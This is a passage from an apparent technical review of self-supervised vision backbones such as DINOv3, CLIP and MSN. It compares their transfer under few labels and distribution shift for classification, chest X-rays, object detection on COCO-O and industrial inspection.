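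On the seventh collection, X-rays of children, all five combinations of backbone and starting weights scored within half a point of one another at 512 pixels. The researchers treat this as a different pattern of transfer, and it may be one. But the test set has only 1,397 images and each score is uncertain by about two points either way, so the test could not have detected a gain of the size seen in adults.

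The advantage held at other hospitals. Models trained on one American collection ranked in much the same order when tested on two others, and ConvNeXt with DINOv3 weights outscored the version with ImageNet weights by 1.3 and 0.9 points. The paper also reports that scores dropped by only 0.9 to 2.7 points outside the training collection. These drops are harder to interpret because the reference score differs between the two target collections, although it comes from a single test set according to the table's caption.

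Frozen features did much worse than fine-tuned ones. A light classifier on the frozen 6.7-billion-weight DINOv3 scored 3 to 5 points below the best fine-tuned model at 512 pixels, although the fine-tuned models are more than seventy times smaller. On ChestX-ray14, a large collection, the frozen model scored 77.7, compared with 79.5 for a transformer pretrained on ImageNet labels. Most of these collections have at least tens of thousands of labelled X-rays, enough to substantially change a backbone's features. With that many labels, fine-tuning raises the score by several points, while the choice of starting weights changes it by about one.

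DINOv3's lead also depended on clean labels. In one collection, it led with 90.3 on clean labels, but when the researchers randomly corrupted 40% of the training labels, it fell to 77.9, below the ImageNet weights at 80.7. Many X-ray collections have labels extracted automatically from written reports, so some label error is normal, though probably less than 40%.

The comparison includes no backbone pretrained on X-rays, so the small differences between general-purpose backbones don't rule out a larger gain from X-ray pretraining. Cole and colleagues cite earlier medical studies in which pretraining on images from the target domain gave significant gains over ImageNet pretraining.

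## Learning from few labels under shift

Most of the chest X-ray collections in the last section had far more labels than most hospitals could produce for a new task. Many papers on self-supervised models therefore include a test with few labels. Three such tests have similar names but measure different things.

| Test | Labelled images | Unlabelled images | Test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
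| Semi-supervised evaluation | 1% or 10% of ImageNet (12,811 or 128,116 images) | the rest of ImageNet | ImageNet validation photographs |
| Low-shot evaluation | a few for each ImageNet class | ImageNet, during pretraining only | ImageNet validation photographs |
| Few-shot episodes | up to about 20 for each of a few new classes | usually none | other images of those classes from the same dataset |

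Standard semi-supervised, low-shot and episodic few-shot evaluations do not include a distribution shift between the labelled images used to train the head and the test images. Semi-supervised and low-shot evaluations usually use ImageNet for pretraining, head training and testing. Episodic evaluations give the backbone new classes, and sometimes a new domain, but the training and test images in each episode come from the same collection. For example, a head trained on five photographs of each warbler species is tested on other photographs from that collection, not on drawings of warblers.

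### SimCLR v2: using the unlabelled images twice

SimCLR v2, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Big Self-Supervised Models are Strong Semi-Supervised Learners*, has three steps:

1. Pretrain a large ResNet on all of ImageNet's photographs with the SimCLR loss.
2. Fine-tune it on the labelled 1% or 10%, keeping the first layer of the projection head, which the original SimCLR threw away.
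3. Run this network (the teacher) on all the photographs, and train a student network to reproduce its predictions.

The loss in the last step contains no true labels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{x}\sum_{y} P^T(y\mid x)\,\log P^S(y\mid x)$$

Here $P^T$ and $P^S$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to class $y$ for photograph $x$. Suppose the teacher gives a photograph 0.7 for "beagle" and 0.3 for "basset hound". A student that gives the same probabilities has a loss of 0.61, while one that gives 0.99 and 0.01 has a loss of 1.39. The loss therefore trains the student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, not just the highest.

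| Network and training | 1% of labels | 10% of labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, labels only | 25.4 | 56.4 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained and fine-tuned | 57.9 | 68.4 |
| ResNet-50, student of the largest network | 73.9 | 77.5 |
| Largest ResNet (795 million weights), pretrained and fine-tuned | 74.9 | 80.1 |
| Largest ResNet, student of itself | 76.6 | 80.9 |

With 1% of the labels, the ResNet-50 student came within three points of the 76.6% reached by a ResNet-50 trained on every label. Network size mattered more when labels were scarce. Replacing the ResNet-50 with the largest network added 17 points after fine-tuning on 1% of the labels, but only about 4 points in supervised training on all of them. Chen and colleagues found this surprising, because a large network could easily overfit 13 images per class. They conjectured that larger networks learn more general features.

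The unlabelled photographs mainly helped a small network learn from a large one. With a mid-sized teacher, a ResNet-50 trained on the labels and the teacher's predictions for the labelled 1% reached 23.6% accuracy. Adding the teacher's predictions for the unlabelled photographs raised this to 69.0%. The largest network gained only 1.7 points from the third step.

The method also used about 1.27 million unlabelled photographs from the same source as the test images, all in the test's 1,000 classes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that real applications may not have such tidy data.

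### Masked Siamese Networks and one label per class

*Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (Assran, Caron and colleagues, 2022) reduced the number of labels to one per class. The method, MSN, hides patches as MAE does but does not reconstruct them. It makes two views of a photograph and removes many of the patches from only one. The network compares each view with a set of learned prototypes, and the loss trains it to assign the masked view to the same prototypes as the unmasked one. An extra term spreads the assignments over all the prototypes, which helps prevent collapse. Hidden patches never enter the transformer, so hiding 70% of them roughly halves the computation.

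The table gives ImageNet accuracy (%) for transformers with about 86 million weights and 16-pixel patches, averaged over three random choices of labelled images.

| Backbone | 1 image per class | 2 images | 5 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSN | 49.8 | 58.9 | 65.5 |
| iBOT | 46.1 | 56.2 | 64.7 |
| DINO | 41.8 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| MAE | 8.2 | 25.0 | 40.5 |

MAE's scores are not quite comparable with those of MSN, iBOT and DINO. Assran and colleagues trained only a linear classifier on frozen features for those three, but also fine-tuned MAE's last block when they had two or five images per class. They suspect that MAE's pixel-reconstruction objective explains its weaker results with few labels. The class information must still be recoverable, because all four methods score between 83.4% and 83.8% after fine-tuning on all of ImageNet's labels.

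MSN's advantage over DINO also depends on labels being scarce. With a smaller transformer and one labelled image per class, MSN reaches 47.1% accuracy and DINO 38.9%, but a linear probe trained on every label gives 76.9% for MSN and 77.0% for DINO. Two backbones that score almost the same under the standard probe can therefore differ by eight points when only 1,000 labels are available.

The best MSN model scored 75.7% with 1% of the labels and a frozen backbone, compared with 74.9% for the largest fine-tuned SimCLR v2 network. The MSN model has about a ninth as many weights, but it uses 4-pixel patches, so it has to process 16 times as many patches as it would with the usual 16-pixel ones.

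### Few labels with large pretrained backbones

Backbones such as DINOv2 have made the older semi-supervised benchmarks too easy. Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* that linear probes on frozen DINOv2 features scored between 83% and 92% on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food101 with limited labels. They built a harder benchmark from six datasets, including textures, satellite images, eye scans and an object-counting task.

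They then tested whether unlabelled images from the new task still help. The four published semi-supervised methods they tried guess labels for the unlabelled images and train on the guesses, usually giving more weight to the confident ones. With a DINOv2 backbone and LoRA, these methods averaged 47.6% to 50.2%, compared with 56.0% for LoRA on the labelled images alone. With CLIP, the methods ranged from 53.7% to 59.7%, compared with 55.7% for the labelled images alone.

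Zhang and colleagues did better by combining the predictions of several fine-tuned networks, some of them CLIP models, to guess each label. This raised DINOv2 to 61.2%. With only DINOv2 networks, the LoRA version reached 56.7%, barely above training on the true labels alone, although a version with a different small trainable module gained 6.4 points. The extra information may therefore have come largely from CLIP.

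Semi-supervised research continues in this form. *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026), for example, freezes the backbone and trains LoRA modules and a head on labelled and unlabelled images. But low-label scores no longer measure the same thing as in 2020. *Follow the Geometry, Not the Model* (2026) tests frozen features with one, two and four labels per class, and warns that DINOv2's scores are not comparable with those of backbones pretrained only on the target dataset's images. DINOv2 was pretrained on 142 million outside images, so its score reflects how useful those images are as well as how well the method uses a few labels.

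Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent few-shot comparison in *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*. They fine-tuned every backbone on 600 small tasks from each of ten datasets, with at most ten labelled images per class. DINOv2 averaged 85.3%, CLIP 82.7%, iBOT 78.0% and MAE 77.4%. A DINOv2 model a quarter of the size still scored 82.8%, so the larger pretraining set probably mattered more than the size of the network. On satellite images, however, DINOv2 scored 87.7%, below the 89.1% of iBOT, which was pretrained only on ImageNet.

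When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of CLIP's image encoder, the model overfit less than one might expect. Full fine-tuning averaged 81.0%, compared with 77.2% for a linear probe and 81.2% to 82.3% for seven methods that train only a small part of the network. They used a much smaller learning rate for the backbone than for the head, which may explain why full fine-tuning did well. Zhang and colleagues found a clearer benefit from training only a small part.

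### Few labels and a shifted test set

Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, tested models trained with few labels on images from shifted distributions. They trained on three amounts of labelled data from each dataset and used no labels from the shifted distribution.

| Dataset | Labelled images | Shifted test |
| --- | --- | --- |
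| ImageNet | 1, 5 or about 13 per class | average of V2, R, Sketch, A and ObjectNet |
| iWildCam | 1,370, 12,973 or 25,931 in all | cameras in new places |
| Camelyon17 | 3,000, 15,000 or 30,000 in all | a different hospital |

"Few" therefore means thousands of labels, and on Camelyon17 at least 1,500 for each of the two classes. The basic comparison uses a simple classifier trained on the features of each frozen backbone. The table gives ID and OOD accuracy (%), averaged over the three amounts of data, for transformers of about the same size. On iWildCam and Camelyon17, the scores are averages of the accuracy on each class.

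| Backbone | ImageNet ID | ImageNet OOD | iWildCam ID | iWildCam OOD | Camelyon17 ID | Camelyon17 OOD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, head built from class names | 67.9 | 57.4 | 9.7 | 16.8 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, head trained on the labels | 50.8 | 27.5 | 23.8 | 19.1 | 84.9 | 77.3 |
| Supervised on ImageNet | – | – | 22.3 | 18.6 | 83.4 | 83.2 |
| MSN | 61.4 | 22.8 | 24.8 | 19.7 | 86.4 | 78.8 |
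| DINO | 56.7 | 22.0 | 27.4 | 19.8 | 86.9 | 84.3 |

(DINO's 22.0 on shifted ImageNet images may be too high, since the paper's separate scores for the three amounts of data average 19.1.)

On ImageNet, CLIP did best with a classification head built from class names, using no labelled images. Replacing that head with one trained on a few labelled photographs per class halved its OOD accuracy. On tumour patches, however, the class-name head did no better than guessing.

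Outside ImageNet, DINO's frozen features outperformed CLIP's, although DINO had learned from about 1.3 million photographs and CLIP from 400 million captioned images. DINO led by seven points on images from the new hospital but by only 0.7 on images from the new cameras, which is too small a lead to show that it was better there.

Singh and colleagues conclude that no backbone is the most robust on every dataset. Among the backbones pretrained on ImageNet, MSN did best on shifted ImageNet images, a smaller MSN on iWildCam and a smaller DINO on Camelyon17. The smaller MSN's lead on iWildCam was slight, at 20.0% against 19.7% for the larger one. Self-supervised transformers generally beat supervised ones and convolutional networks of similar size, but on Camelyon17 the supervised transformer in the table beat MSN by more than four points at the new hospital.

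More labels did not always help under shift. DINO's accuracy at the new hospital fell from 86.4% with 3,000 labelled patches to 83.9% with 15,000 and 82.7% with 30,000. Full fine-tuning on all 302,436 patches gave 81.8%. The head may have learned more about the staining at the original hospitals as it saw more of their slides, but Camelyon17 scores vary so much between training runs that the drop could also be noise.

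### Do robustness methods still work with few labels?

Singh and colleagues also tried LP-FT, WiSE-FT and model soups, the fine-tuning and averaging methods described earlier, in each setting. The table shows how many points of OOD accuracy LP-FT added to DINO.

| Dataset | Fewest labels | Middle amount | Most of the three | All labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | +3.0 | +5.1 | +4.7 | −0.6 |
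| iWildCam | +4.6 | +5.2 | +6.4 | −0.3 |
| Camelyon17 | −1.0 | −4.4 | −2.5 | +8.6 |

On Camelyon17, LP-FT and WiSE-FT both helped with all the labels and hurt with few. The paper therefore warns that robustness with full data may not carry over to few labels. On ImageNet and iWildCam, LP-FT showed the opposite pattern.

On iWildCam and Camelyon17, the baseline also changes with the number of labels, from a frozen backbone when labels are few to full fine-tuning when there are many. On Camelyon17, LP-FT scored 85.4% with the fewest labels, one point below the frozen backbone's 86.4%. With all labels it scored 90.4%, 8.6 points above full fine-tuning's 81.8%. So part of the reversal comes from the stronger baseline when labels are few.

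WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only combination that significantly improved robustness on all three datasets, with both few and many labels. On Camelyon17, however, the best mixing weight was $\alpha = 1$, which means no averaging, so the result there doesn't support averaging on tissue slides. The best model was a fine-tuned CLIP whose head was initialised from the class names. Averaging half and half lowered its score at the new hospital from 87.7% to 60.0%.

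Fine-tuning also changes the comparison between CLIP and DINO. On iWildCam's new cameras, CLIP fine-tuned with WiSE-FT scored 22.9%, 31.6% and 35.4% as the number of labels grew, while DINO fine-tuned with LP-FT scored about 18%, 27% and 30%. DINO's advantage outside ImageNet therefore holds for frozen features, and a user who can fine-tune might well prefer CLIP.

The effective robustness scores in this study are less useful for Camelyon17 than for the other datasets because the baseline fitted Camelyon17 poorly ($R^2$ of 0.50, against 0.94 for ImageNet and 0.96 for iWildCam). Miller and colleagues had found much the same. The runs were also noisy. For example, CLIP with LP-FT had a standard deviation of 6.6 points over two runs with the fewest Camelyon17 labels.

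Papers on adapting CLIP sometimes add a smaller test of the same kind. *Beyond Class Tokens* (2025) trains six methods on 16 images per ImageNet class, and they score 63.0% to 66.4% on ImageNet but 33.0% to 36.5% on ImageNet-Sketch. The closest evidence for DINOv3 is a forensics test by Yu and colleagues. Their training set was small and came from a single source, yet the best LoRA model averaged an F1 of 0.774 across five test sets, compared with 0.530 for the strongest earlier specialised method.

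### Does ImageNet accuracy predict few-shot accuracy?

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification Again*, compared ImageNet accuracy with few-shot accuracy for 32 self-supervised models and 36 supervised ones. Few-shot accuracy rose with ImageNet accuracy for the self-supervised models, but for the supervised models it did so only up to an ImageNet accuracy of about 77%. Above that level, few-shot accuracy on datasets such as aircraft, birds and textures fell as ImageNet accuracy rose. This resembles what Sariyildiz and colleagues found for classes far from ImageNet.

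The correlation between ImageNet and few-shot accuracy among self-supervised models is partly a result of how the two were measured. Luo and colleagues measured ImageNet accuracy with k-nearest neighbours and few-shot accuracy by assigning each image to the nearest class centre. Both tests compare distances between frozen features, so a backbone that does well on one is more likely to do well on the other. Luo and colleagues argue that the choice of few-shot classifier doesn't matter, because changing it left their ranking of pretraining methods essentially the same, but that ranking did not include MAE.

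ImageNet accuracy from frozen features is a reasonable guide to few-shot accuracy from frozen features, but it can be a poor one once the backbone is fine-tuned. In the MSN paper, MAE trailed iBOT by 38 points with one labelled image per ImageNet class. After fine-tuning on the 2026 few-shot benchmark, the two were 0.6 points apart, within the margin of error. Even with frozen features, ImageNet accuracy did not predict performance on skin lesions in Ericsson and colleagues' few-shot results.

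### What one labelled image per class can show

A score from so few images depends heavily on which images are chosen. When Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a small DINOv2 on one satellite image per class in 2026, the 95% interval for a single task ran from below 50% to above 80%. The scores in the MSN paper vary much less, and MSN's own have standard deviations of 0.1 to 0.6 points at one image per class. This is probably because ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an unlucky choice for one class barely affects the average, whereas EuroSAT has only ten. The choice of images therefore does not explain the eight-point gap between MSN and DINO, but a similar gap on one EuroSAT task would be weak evidence that one model is better.

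Few-shot papers usually average accuracy over hundreds of episodes, but the margins of error they report can be far too small. Lafargue, Smith and colleagues (2024) explain why in *Oops, I Sampled it Again*, using a texture dataset with 840 test images. A typical evaluation draws 600 episodes of 100 images each, so it uses every image about 70 times. The reported margin reflects how much the average would change with new episodes from the same 840 images, but not with new images. For one CLIP classifier, the usual margin was ±0.5 points, but it grew to ±4.5 when each image could appear only once, which allows at most eight episodes. DINO beat CLIP on textures under the usual margins, but the result was inconclusive under the wider ones.

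Running both methods on the same episodes makes the comparison more precise, because episodes hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. On a set of traffic signs, the accuracies of two methods had a correlation of 0.675. If each method's accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 points across episodes, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about 8 points on shared episodes, compared with 14 on separate ones.

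The classifier on top of the features also matters. Singh and colleagues compared three classifiers on a small MSN backbone. Switching from logistic regression to a classifier based on cosine similarity lowered in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet from 59.0% to 48.6%, but raised accuracy at Camelyon17's new hospital from 69.7% to 75.7%. That six-point gain is nearly as large as DINO's lead over CLIP at the same hospital.

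Settings such as the learning rate are even harder to choose, because a user with one image per class has no labelled images left for validation. Across ten EuroSAT tasks with one image per class, the best learning rate for the backbone varied 25-fold. Some papers choose settings using labels that such a user would not have. *Channel Importance Matters in Few-Shot Image Classification* (2022) reports choosing its fine-tuning settings on the test set. Singh and colleagues trained on as few as 1,000 ImageNet photographs but validated on 50,000 labelled ones, so their scores apply to a user with far more labels than the training set contains.

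Researchers have proposed several more realistic procedures:

- Luo and colleagues (2026) fine-tune with a whole grid of settings and average the outputs. On EuroSAT, nine combinations of learning rates scored between 42% and 71% individually, and their average prediction scored 70%.
- Zhang and colleagues choose settings with seven measures that need only unlabelled images. The chosen settings were 2.6 points from the best available on average, compared with 8.9 for a random choice.
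- *Few-shot Adaptation to Distribution Shifts By Mixing Source and Target Embeddings* (2023) uses cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the few labelled images. Its labels come from the shifted distribution, and accuracy mostly fell by less than 10% compared with using a large validation set. This needs at least two images per class.

Even a well-chosen classifier doesn't come with a reliable estimate of its accuracy. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2023) points out that few-shot benchmarks report the average over many tasks, while a user has one task and needs to know whether its predictions are safe to act on. A benchmark average can't tell this to a clinic with five labelled scans per condition, and if the clinic's new scans come from a different machine, the labelled ones may not show whether the classifier still works on them.

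## Object detection and other tasks that depend on location

Most of the tests so far need one answer per image, but a detector has to label every object and draw a box around it. Its features must therefore encode each object's position and size. This partly conflicts with classification, which benefits from features that ignore both. In a vision transformer, classifiers usually use the class token and detectors usually use the patch vectors, so a backbone can have an excellent class token but poor patch vectors.

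### How mAP scores a detector

Detection scores are based on intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the predicted box and the true box share, divided by the total area they cover. If the true box is 100 pixels square and a predicted box of the same size lies 10 pixels too far right, they share 9,000 of 11,000 pixels, an IoU of 0.82. For an object 20 pixels square, the same 10-pixel error gives 200 of 600 pixels, an IoU of 0.33, so small objects need much finer location information.

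Suppose the test images contain three dogs, and a detector returns four "dog" boxes. In order of confidence, they are a box that fits a dog with an IoU of 0.92, a box on a cushion, a box that fits another dog with an IoU of 0.62, and a box on a cat. If an IoU of 0.5 is enough to count as correct, the results build up like this:

| Boxes counted | Precision (share of boxes that are right) | Recall (share of dogs found) |
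| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

Average precision is roughly the area under the precision-recall curve. The first dog found adds a third of the recall at precision 1, the second adds a third at precision 0.67, and the missed dog adds nothing, so the total is 0.56. At a threshold of 0.65, the third box no longer counts and the average precision falls to 0.33. The usual score averages over ten thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95. Here, three thresholds give 0.56, six give 0.33 and one gives zero, for an average of 0.37. Averaging over all the classes as well gives mAP, usually written as a percentage.

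### Long training can hide the backbone

Researchers can fine-tune the backbone together with the detector, or freeze the backbone and train only the detector. Most use COCO, which has about 118,000 training photographs of everyday scenes, labelled with 80 kinds of object.

Fine-tuning on COCO is a weak test of pre-training because COCO has enough labels for a network to learn most of what it needs. He, Girshick and Dollár (2018), in *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, trained detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone that started from either random weights or supervised ImageNet weights. The table gives mAP on COCO by number of training steps.

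| Starting weights | 180,000 | 270,000 | 360,000 | 450,000 | 540,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 36.8 | 39.5 | 40.6 | 40.7 | 41.3 |
| ImageNet | 40.3 | 40.8 | 40.9 | 40.9 | 41.1 |

ImageNet pretraining appears to add 3.5 points on COCO after 180,000 training steps, a common length at the time, but nothing after 540,000. The comparison at the longer schedule is fair because the pretrained network had already gone through ImageNet's 1.28 million images about a hundred times. Networks trained from random weights also caught up when they used only a tenth of COCO's training images. Fine-tuned detection scores can therefore reflect how quickly a backbone adapts more than how good its features are. This may partly explain why ImageNet accuracy predicted Ericsson and colleagues' fine-tuned detection scores so poorly.

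A frozen backbone doesn't change during training, but the detector on top of it is much bigger than a linear probe. For DINOv3, the probe has about 4 million weights and the detector has 100 million. With enough labelled boxes, a detector that large can make up for a lot that the features lack.

### COCO-O: six kinds of shifted image

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) built *COCO-O*, a shifted test set for detectors trained on COCO. They searched the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog + car" and drew 26,624 boxes on 6,782 images, using COCO's 80 classes. The images change how objects look by showing them in bad weather or as paintings, cartoons, tattoos, sketches or handmade objects such as origami and toys. A detector can also fail when an object appears without the things that usually surround it, which the section on shortcuts covers.

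A standard detector with a supervised ResNet-50 backbone falls from 37.4 on COCO to 16.4 on COCO-O. It does best on weather (25.1) and worst on sketches (9.8) and tattoos (10.1). Mao and colleagues also tried other ways of pretraining the same ResNet-50:

| Pretraining | COCO | COCO-O |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (longer training on COCO) | 37.2 | 16.1 |
| ImageNet labels | 37.4 | 16.4 |
| MoCo-v2 | 37.5 | 16.7 |
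| SwAV | 38.6 | 15.5 |
| ImageNet labels, newer recipe | 40.8 | 19.0 |
| ImageNet labels, then whole detector on Objects365 | 42.1 | 19.3 |

Pretraining on ImageNet with labels or with MoCo-v2 barely beat training from scratch, even under distribution shift. SwAV did better than both on COCO but worse on COCO-O. The same reversal occurred with a second type of detector, so it is probably not noise. SwAV trailed MoCo-v2 most on cartoons and sketches, and a later version of MoCo also beat it easily on ImageNet-Sketch.

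Objects365 is a larger detection dataset, with 365 classes and, by Siméoni and colleagues' count, about 2.5 million images. Training a detector on it first added 4.7 points on COCO and 2.9 on COCO-O, far more than any difference between the two self-supervised backbones. Two backbones are therefore hard to compare if only one of the detectors had this extra data.

COCO-O comes with its own effective robustness score, which is simpler than the logit version described earlier:

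$$\mathrm{ER} = \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO-O}} - 0.45 \times \mathrm{mAP}_{\text{COCO}}$$

Mao and colleagues got the slope of 0.45 by fitting a line to 11 classic detectors, and their formula has no constant term. These older detectors score roughly 36 to 46 on COCO, so applying the line to a detector that scores 65 is a long extrapolation. For a COCO score of 65.6, the formula predicts 29.5 on COCO-O. A line with a slope of 1 on the logit scale, drawn through the standard detector's COCO and COCO-O scores, would predict about 38.5. The slope of 1 is only an assumption, but the difference between the predictions shows that a modern detector's effective robustness score depends a lot on the shape of the baseline.

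### DINOv3 with a frozen backbone

Siméoni and colleagues kept the largest DINOv3 frozen and trained a transformer-based detector on top. To find both large and small objects, they cut each image into nine windows, ran the backbone on each window and on a shrunken copy of the whole image, and joined the results. The detector uses features from four depths of the network at every position. They trained it for more than 20 passes through Objects365 and then 12 through COCO.

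The table compares it with two fine-tuned systems. EVA-02 is a vision transformer with about 300 million weights, and PEspatial is a version of Perception Encoder adapted for tasks that depend on location.

| Backbone | Weights trained for detection | COCO | COCO-O | Effective robustness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EVA-02, fine-tuned | 300 million | 65.4 | 63.7 | 34.3 |
| PEspatial, fine-tuned | 2 billion | 65.3 | 64.0 | 34.7 |
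| DINOv3, frozen | 100 million | 65.6 | 66.4 | 36.8 |

The formula reproduces the last column to within rounding. It subtracts about 29.4 or 29.5 from the COCO-O score of all three systems, so effective robustness adds no information here beyond that score.

The three models score about the same on COCO. DINOv3 leads EVA-02 by 0.2 points when tested on images with a shorter side of 2,048 pixels, but at 1,536 pixels it scores 65.4, the same as EVA-02. DINOv3's 2.7-point lead on COCO-O is more substantial. A frozen backbone that matches fine-tuned ones is also useful because the same features can serve several tasks at once.

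The source of DINOv3's lead on COCO-O is harder to identify. Its backbone has more than twenty times as many weights as EVA-02, the detectors differ, and the comparison includes neither a fine-tuned DINOv3 nor a DINOv3 detector trained on COCO alone. Mao and colleagues had already warned that large pretrained models may do well on COCO-O because their training data included similar images. DINOv3's 1.7 billion Instagram training images surely include snow, cartoons and tattoos.

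DINOv3 also scores higher on COCO-O than on COCO, probably because the two sets are not equally hard. COCO-O has about four labelled objects per image, compared with about seven in COCO. Mao and colleagues found that COCO-O's greater share of single-object images made a negligible difference, but they tested much weaker detectors, which presumably struggled mainly with the unfamiliar styles.

### Finding objects with no training at all

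Unsupervised object discovery uses no trained detector. TokenCut, the method that Siméoni and colleagues used, links an image's patches by the similarity of their vectors and splits them into two groups. It then draws a box around the group that seems to be the object. An image counts as correct if the box overlaps any labelled object with an IoU above 0.5. The task is much easier than detection because it requires only one box per image and no class names, but there is no trained head to compensate for poor patch vectors.

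The table compares scores on PASCAL VOC 2007 photographs with ImageNet linear-probe accuracy. The linear-probe figure for DINO comes from the MSN paper, so its protocol differs slightly from the others.

| Backbone | ImageNet probe (%) | Objects found (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DINO, small transformer | 77.0 | 61.1 |
| Web-DINO | 85.9 | 26.1 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 55.6 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 66.1 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 20.5 |
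| PEcore | 89.3 | 14.2 |

PEcore has the best class token but finds the fewest objects. The original DINO, with around 21 million weights, finds more objects than a DINOv2 about fifty times its size. DINOv3 is the first of the large models here to do well on both class token quality and object finding.

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, found one reason for DINOv2's trouble. In its largest version, about 2% of the patch vectors are roughly ten times longer than the rest. They appear around layer 15 of 40, mostly in plain background that looks like its surroundings, and only after a third of the training. To find out what these vectors contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on them:

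- A linear model could tell where in the image an ordinary patch came from 41.7% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time for a long one.
- A linear classifier named the aircraft model from one ordinary patch with 17.1% accuracy and from one long patch with 79.1%. The class token gave 87.3%.

So these patches carry information about the whole image but have lost much of the information about their own location. Darcet and colleagues argue that a large network, trained for long enough, comes to use redundant patches as storage. They add a few extra tokens, called registers, that belong to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. With four registers, the long vectors vanished. A DINOv2 model's object discovery score on VOC 2007, using an older method called LOST, rose from 35.3 to 55.4, while its ImageNet accuracy rose only from 84.3% to 84.8%. Registers also removed the long vectors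 from OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, but its discovery score fell slightly, from 38.8 to 37.1.

The long vectors also cannot explain DINOv2's 55.6 in the table, because Siméoni and colleagues tested a version that already had registers. The cause is probably the problem that Gram anchoring addresses. During long training, the patch vectors grow more similar to the class token and unrelated patches start to look alike, although the vectors' lengths stay normal. A method that groups patches by similarity will then group the wrong ones. Gram anchoring raised DINOv3's segmentation score on ADE20K, a set of varied scenes, from 50.3 to 55.7, and lowered its ImageNet score by about 0.2 points. The segmentation score is mean IoU, the same overlap measure applied to labelled regions and averaged over classes. No one has reported the discovery score of a DINOv3 without Gram anchoring in this comparison,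 so bigger networks and better data could account for part of the recovery.

The 6.7-billion-parameter model had a different fault, even with registers: a few of the 4,096 numbers in each feature vector became far larger than the others, in every patch of every image. Siméoni and colleagues advise applying the network's final normalisation to last-layer features and rescaling features from earlier layers. This matters for detectors that use features from several layers.

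A patch vector also depends on what else is in the picture. *Object Context Leaves a Halo* (2026) found that in DINOv2 with registers, the vectors for background within about 16 pixels of an object changed 8–20% more than those for distant background when the surroundings changed. The effect was strongest in the middle layers and faded towards the output. Cutting a large image into tiles, as many detection systems do, could therefore alter the features near the cuts, though probably not by much if the detector uses only the last layer's features.

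### Factories, X-rays and satellites

Gharbage, Teulière and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Transfer Learning for Industrial Inspection*, compared a small ConvNeXt (29 million weights) pretrained with ImageNet labels against the same network pretrained by distilling DINOv3. They tested each version both frozen and fine-tuned.

| Task | Training images | ImageNet, frozen | DINOv3, frozen | ImageNet, fine-tuned | DINOv3, fine-tuned |
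| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Steel defects (segmentation) | 5,332 | 62.0 | 62.4 | 63.0 | 64.0 |
| Rubber ring defects (segmentation) | 158 | 73.3 | 72.3 | 73.3 | 75.6 |
| Aircraft from above (outlines) | 4,474 | 72.9 | 70.4 | 82.9 | 84.5 |
| Casting defects in X-rays (detection) | 706 | 21.3 | 7.9 | 29.7 | 27.8 |

On ordinary colour images, DINOv3 weights gave no clear advantage when frozen and a small advantage after fine-tuning. The paper's text reports a segmentation gain of 10.29 points over ImageNet weights, but its table shows gains of 1.0 and 2.3. Every figure comes from a single training run, and the rubber ring test has only 39 images, so differences of a point or two are weak evidence.

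The 13-point gap on frozen X-ray features is too large to dismiss in the same way. Gharbage and colleagues plausibly attribute it to how little X-rays resemble web photographs, but they used fixed training settings for all the ConvNeXt detectors, and a setting that didn't suit the DINOv3 features could have widened the gap. DINOv3 doesn't do worse on every X-ray task. On adult chest X-rays, where the classifiers had far more training images, a fine-tuned ConvNeXt did slightly better with DINOv3 weights than with ImageNet weights. A manufacturer with a few hundred X-rays of castings should probably try ImageNet weights first, while one with colour photographs and time to fine-tune has a mild reason to prefer DINOv3.

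Pretraining on web images can work well for detecting objects in aerial images. Siméoni and colleagues trained a second 6.7-billion-parameter DINOv3 on 493 million satellite images and compared it with the web-trained one, keeping both frozen. On DIOR, an aerial detection benchmark, the web model scored 80.5 mAP and the satellite model 76.6. The best earlier system, which was built for satellite data and fine-tuned, scored 79.5. The satellite model was better at estimating tree height, with an average error of 3.2 metres on a shifted test set, against 3.6 for the web model. Cole and colleagues had found that pretraining on images from the same domain as the test always worked best, but they used a million images from each collection. The web-trained DINOv3 had over three times as many images as the satellite one, which may explain its better detection score. Detecting ships or stadiums from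 above may also need much the same features as detecting objects in photographs, whereas judging height depends on shadows and on the particular sensor.

### When a better backbone makes the system worse

In *Align or Fail*, Nguyen, Zendel and colleagues (2026) replaced the feature extractor in ODISE with DINOv2 or DINOv3. ODISE divides an image into regions and names each one with a frozen CLIP model, choosing from any list of words the user supplies. They trained the system on COCO only and tested it on street and railway images. The COCO and street scores are panoptic quality, which combines how well the regions fit with how many the system finds and names correctly. The railway score is mean IoU.

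| Feature extractor | COCO | Cityscapes (streets) | Mapillary (streets) | RailSem19 (railways) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 55.4 | 40.9 | 17.1 | 29.0 |
| DINOv2 | 54.8 | 41.8 | 15.6 | 26.7 |
| DINOv3 | 57.0 | 19.2 | 7.1 | 8.0 |
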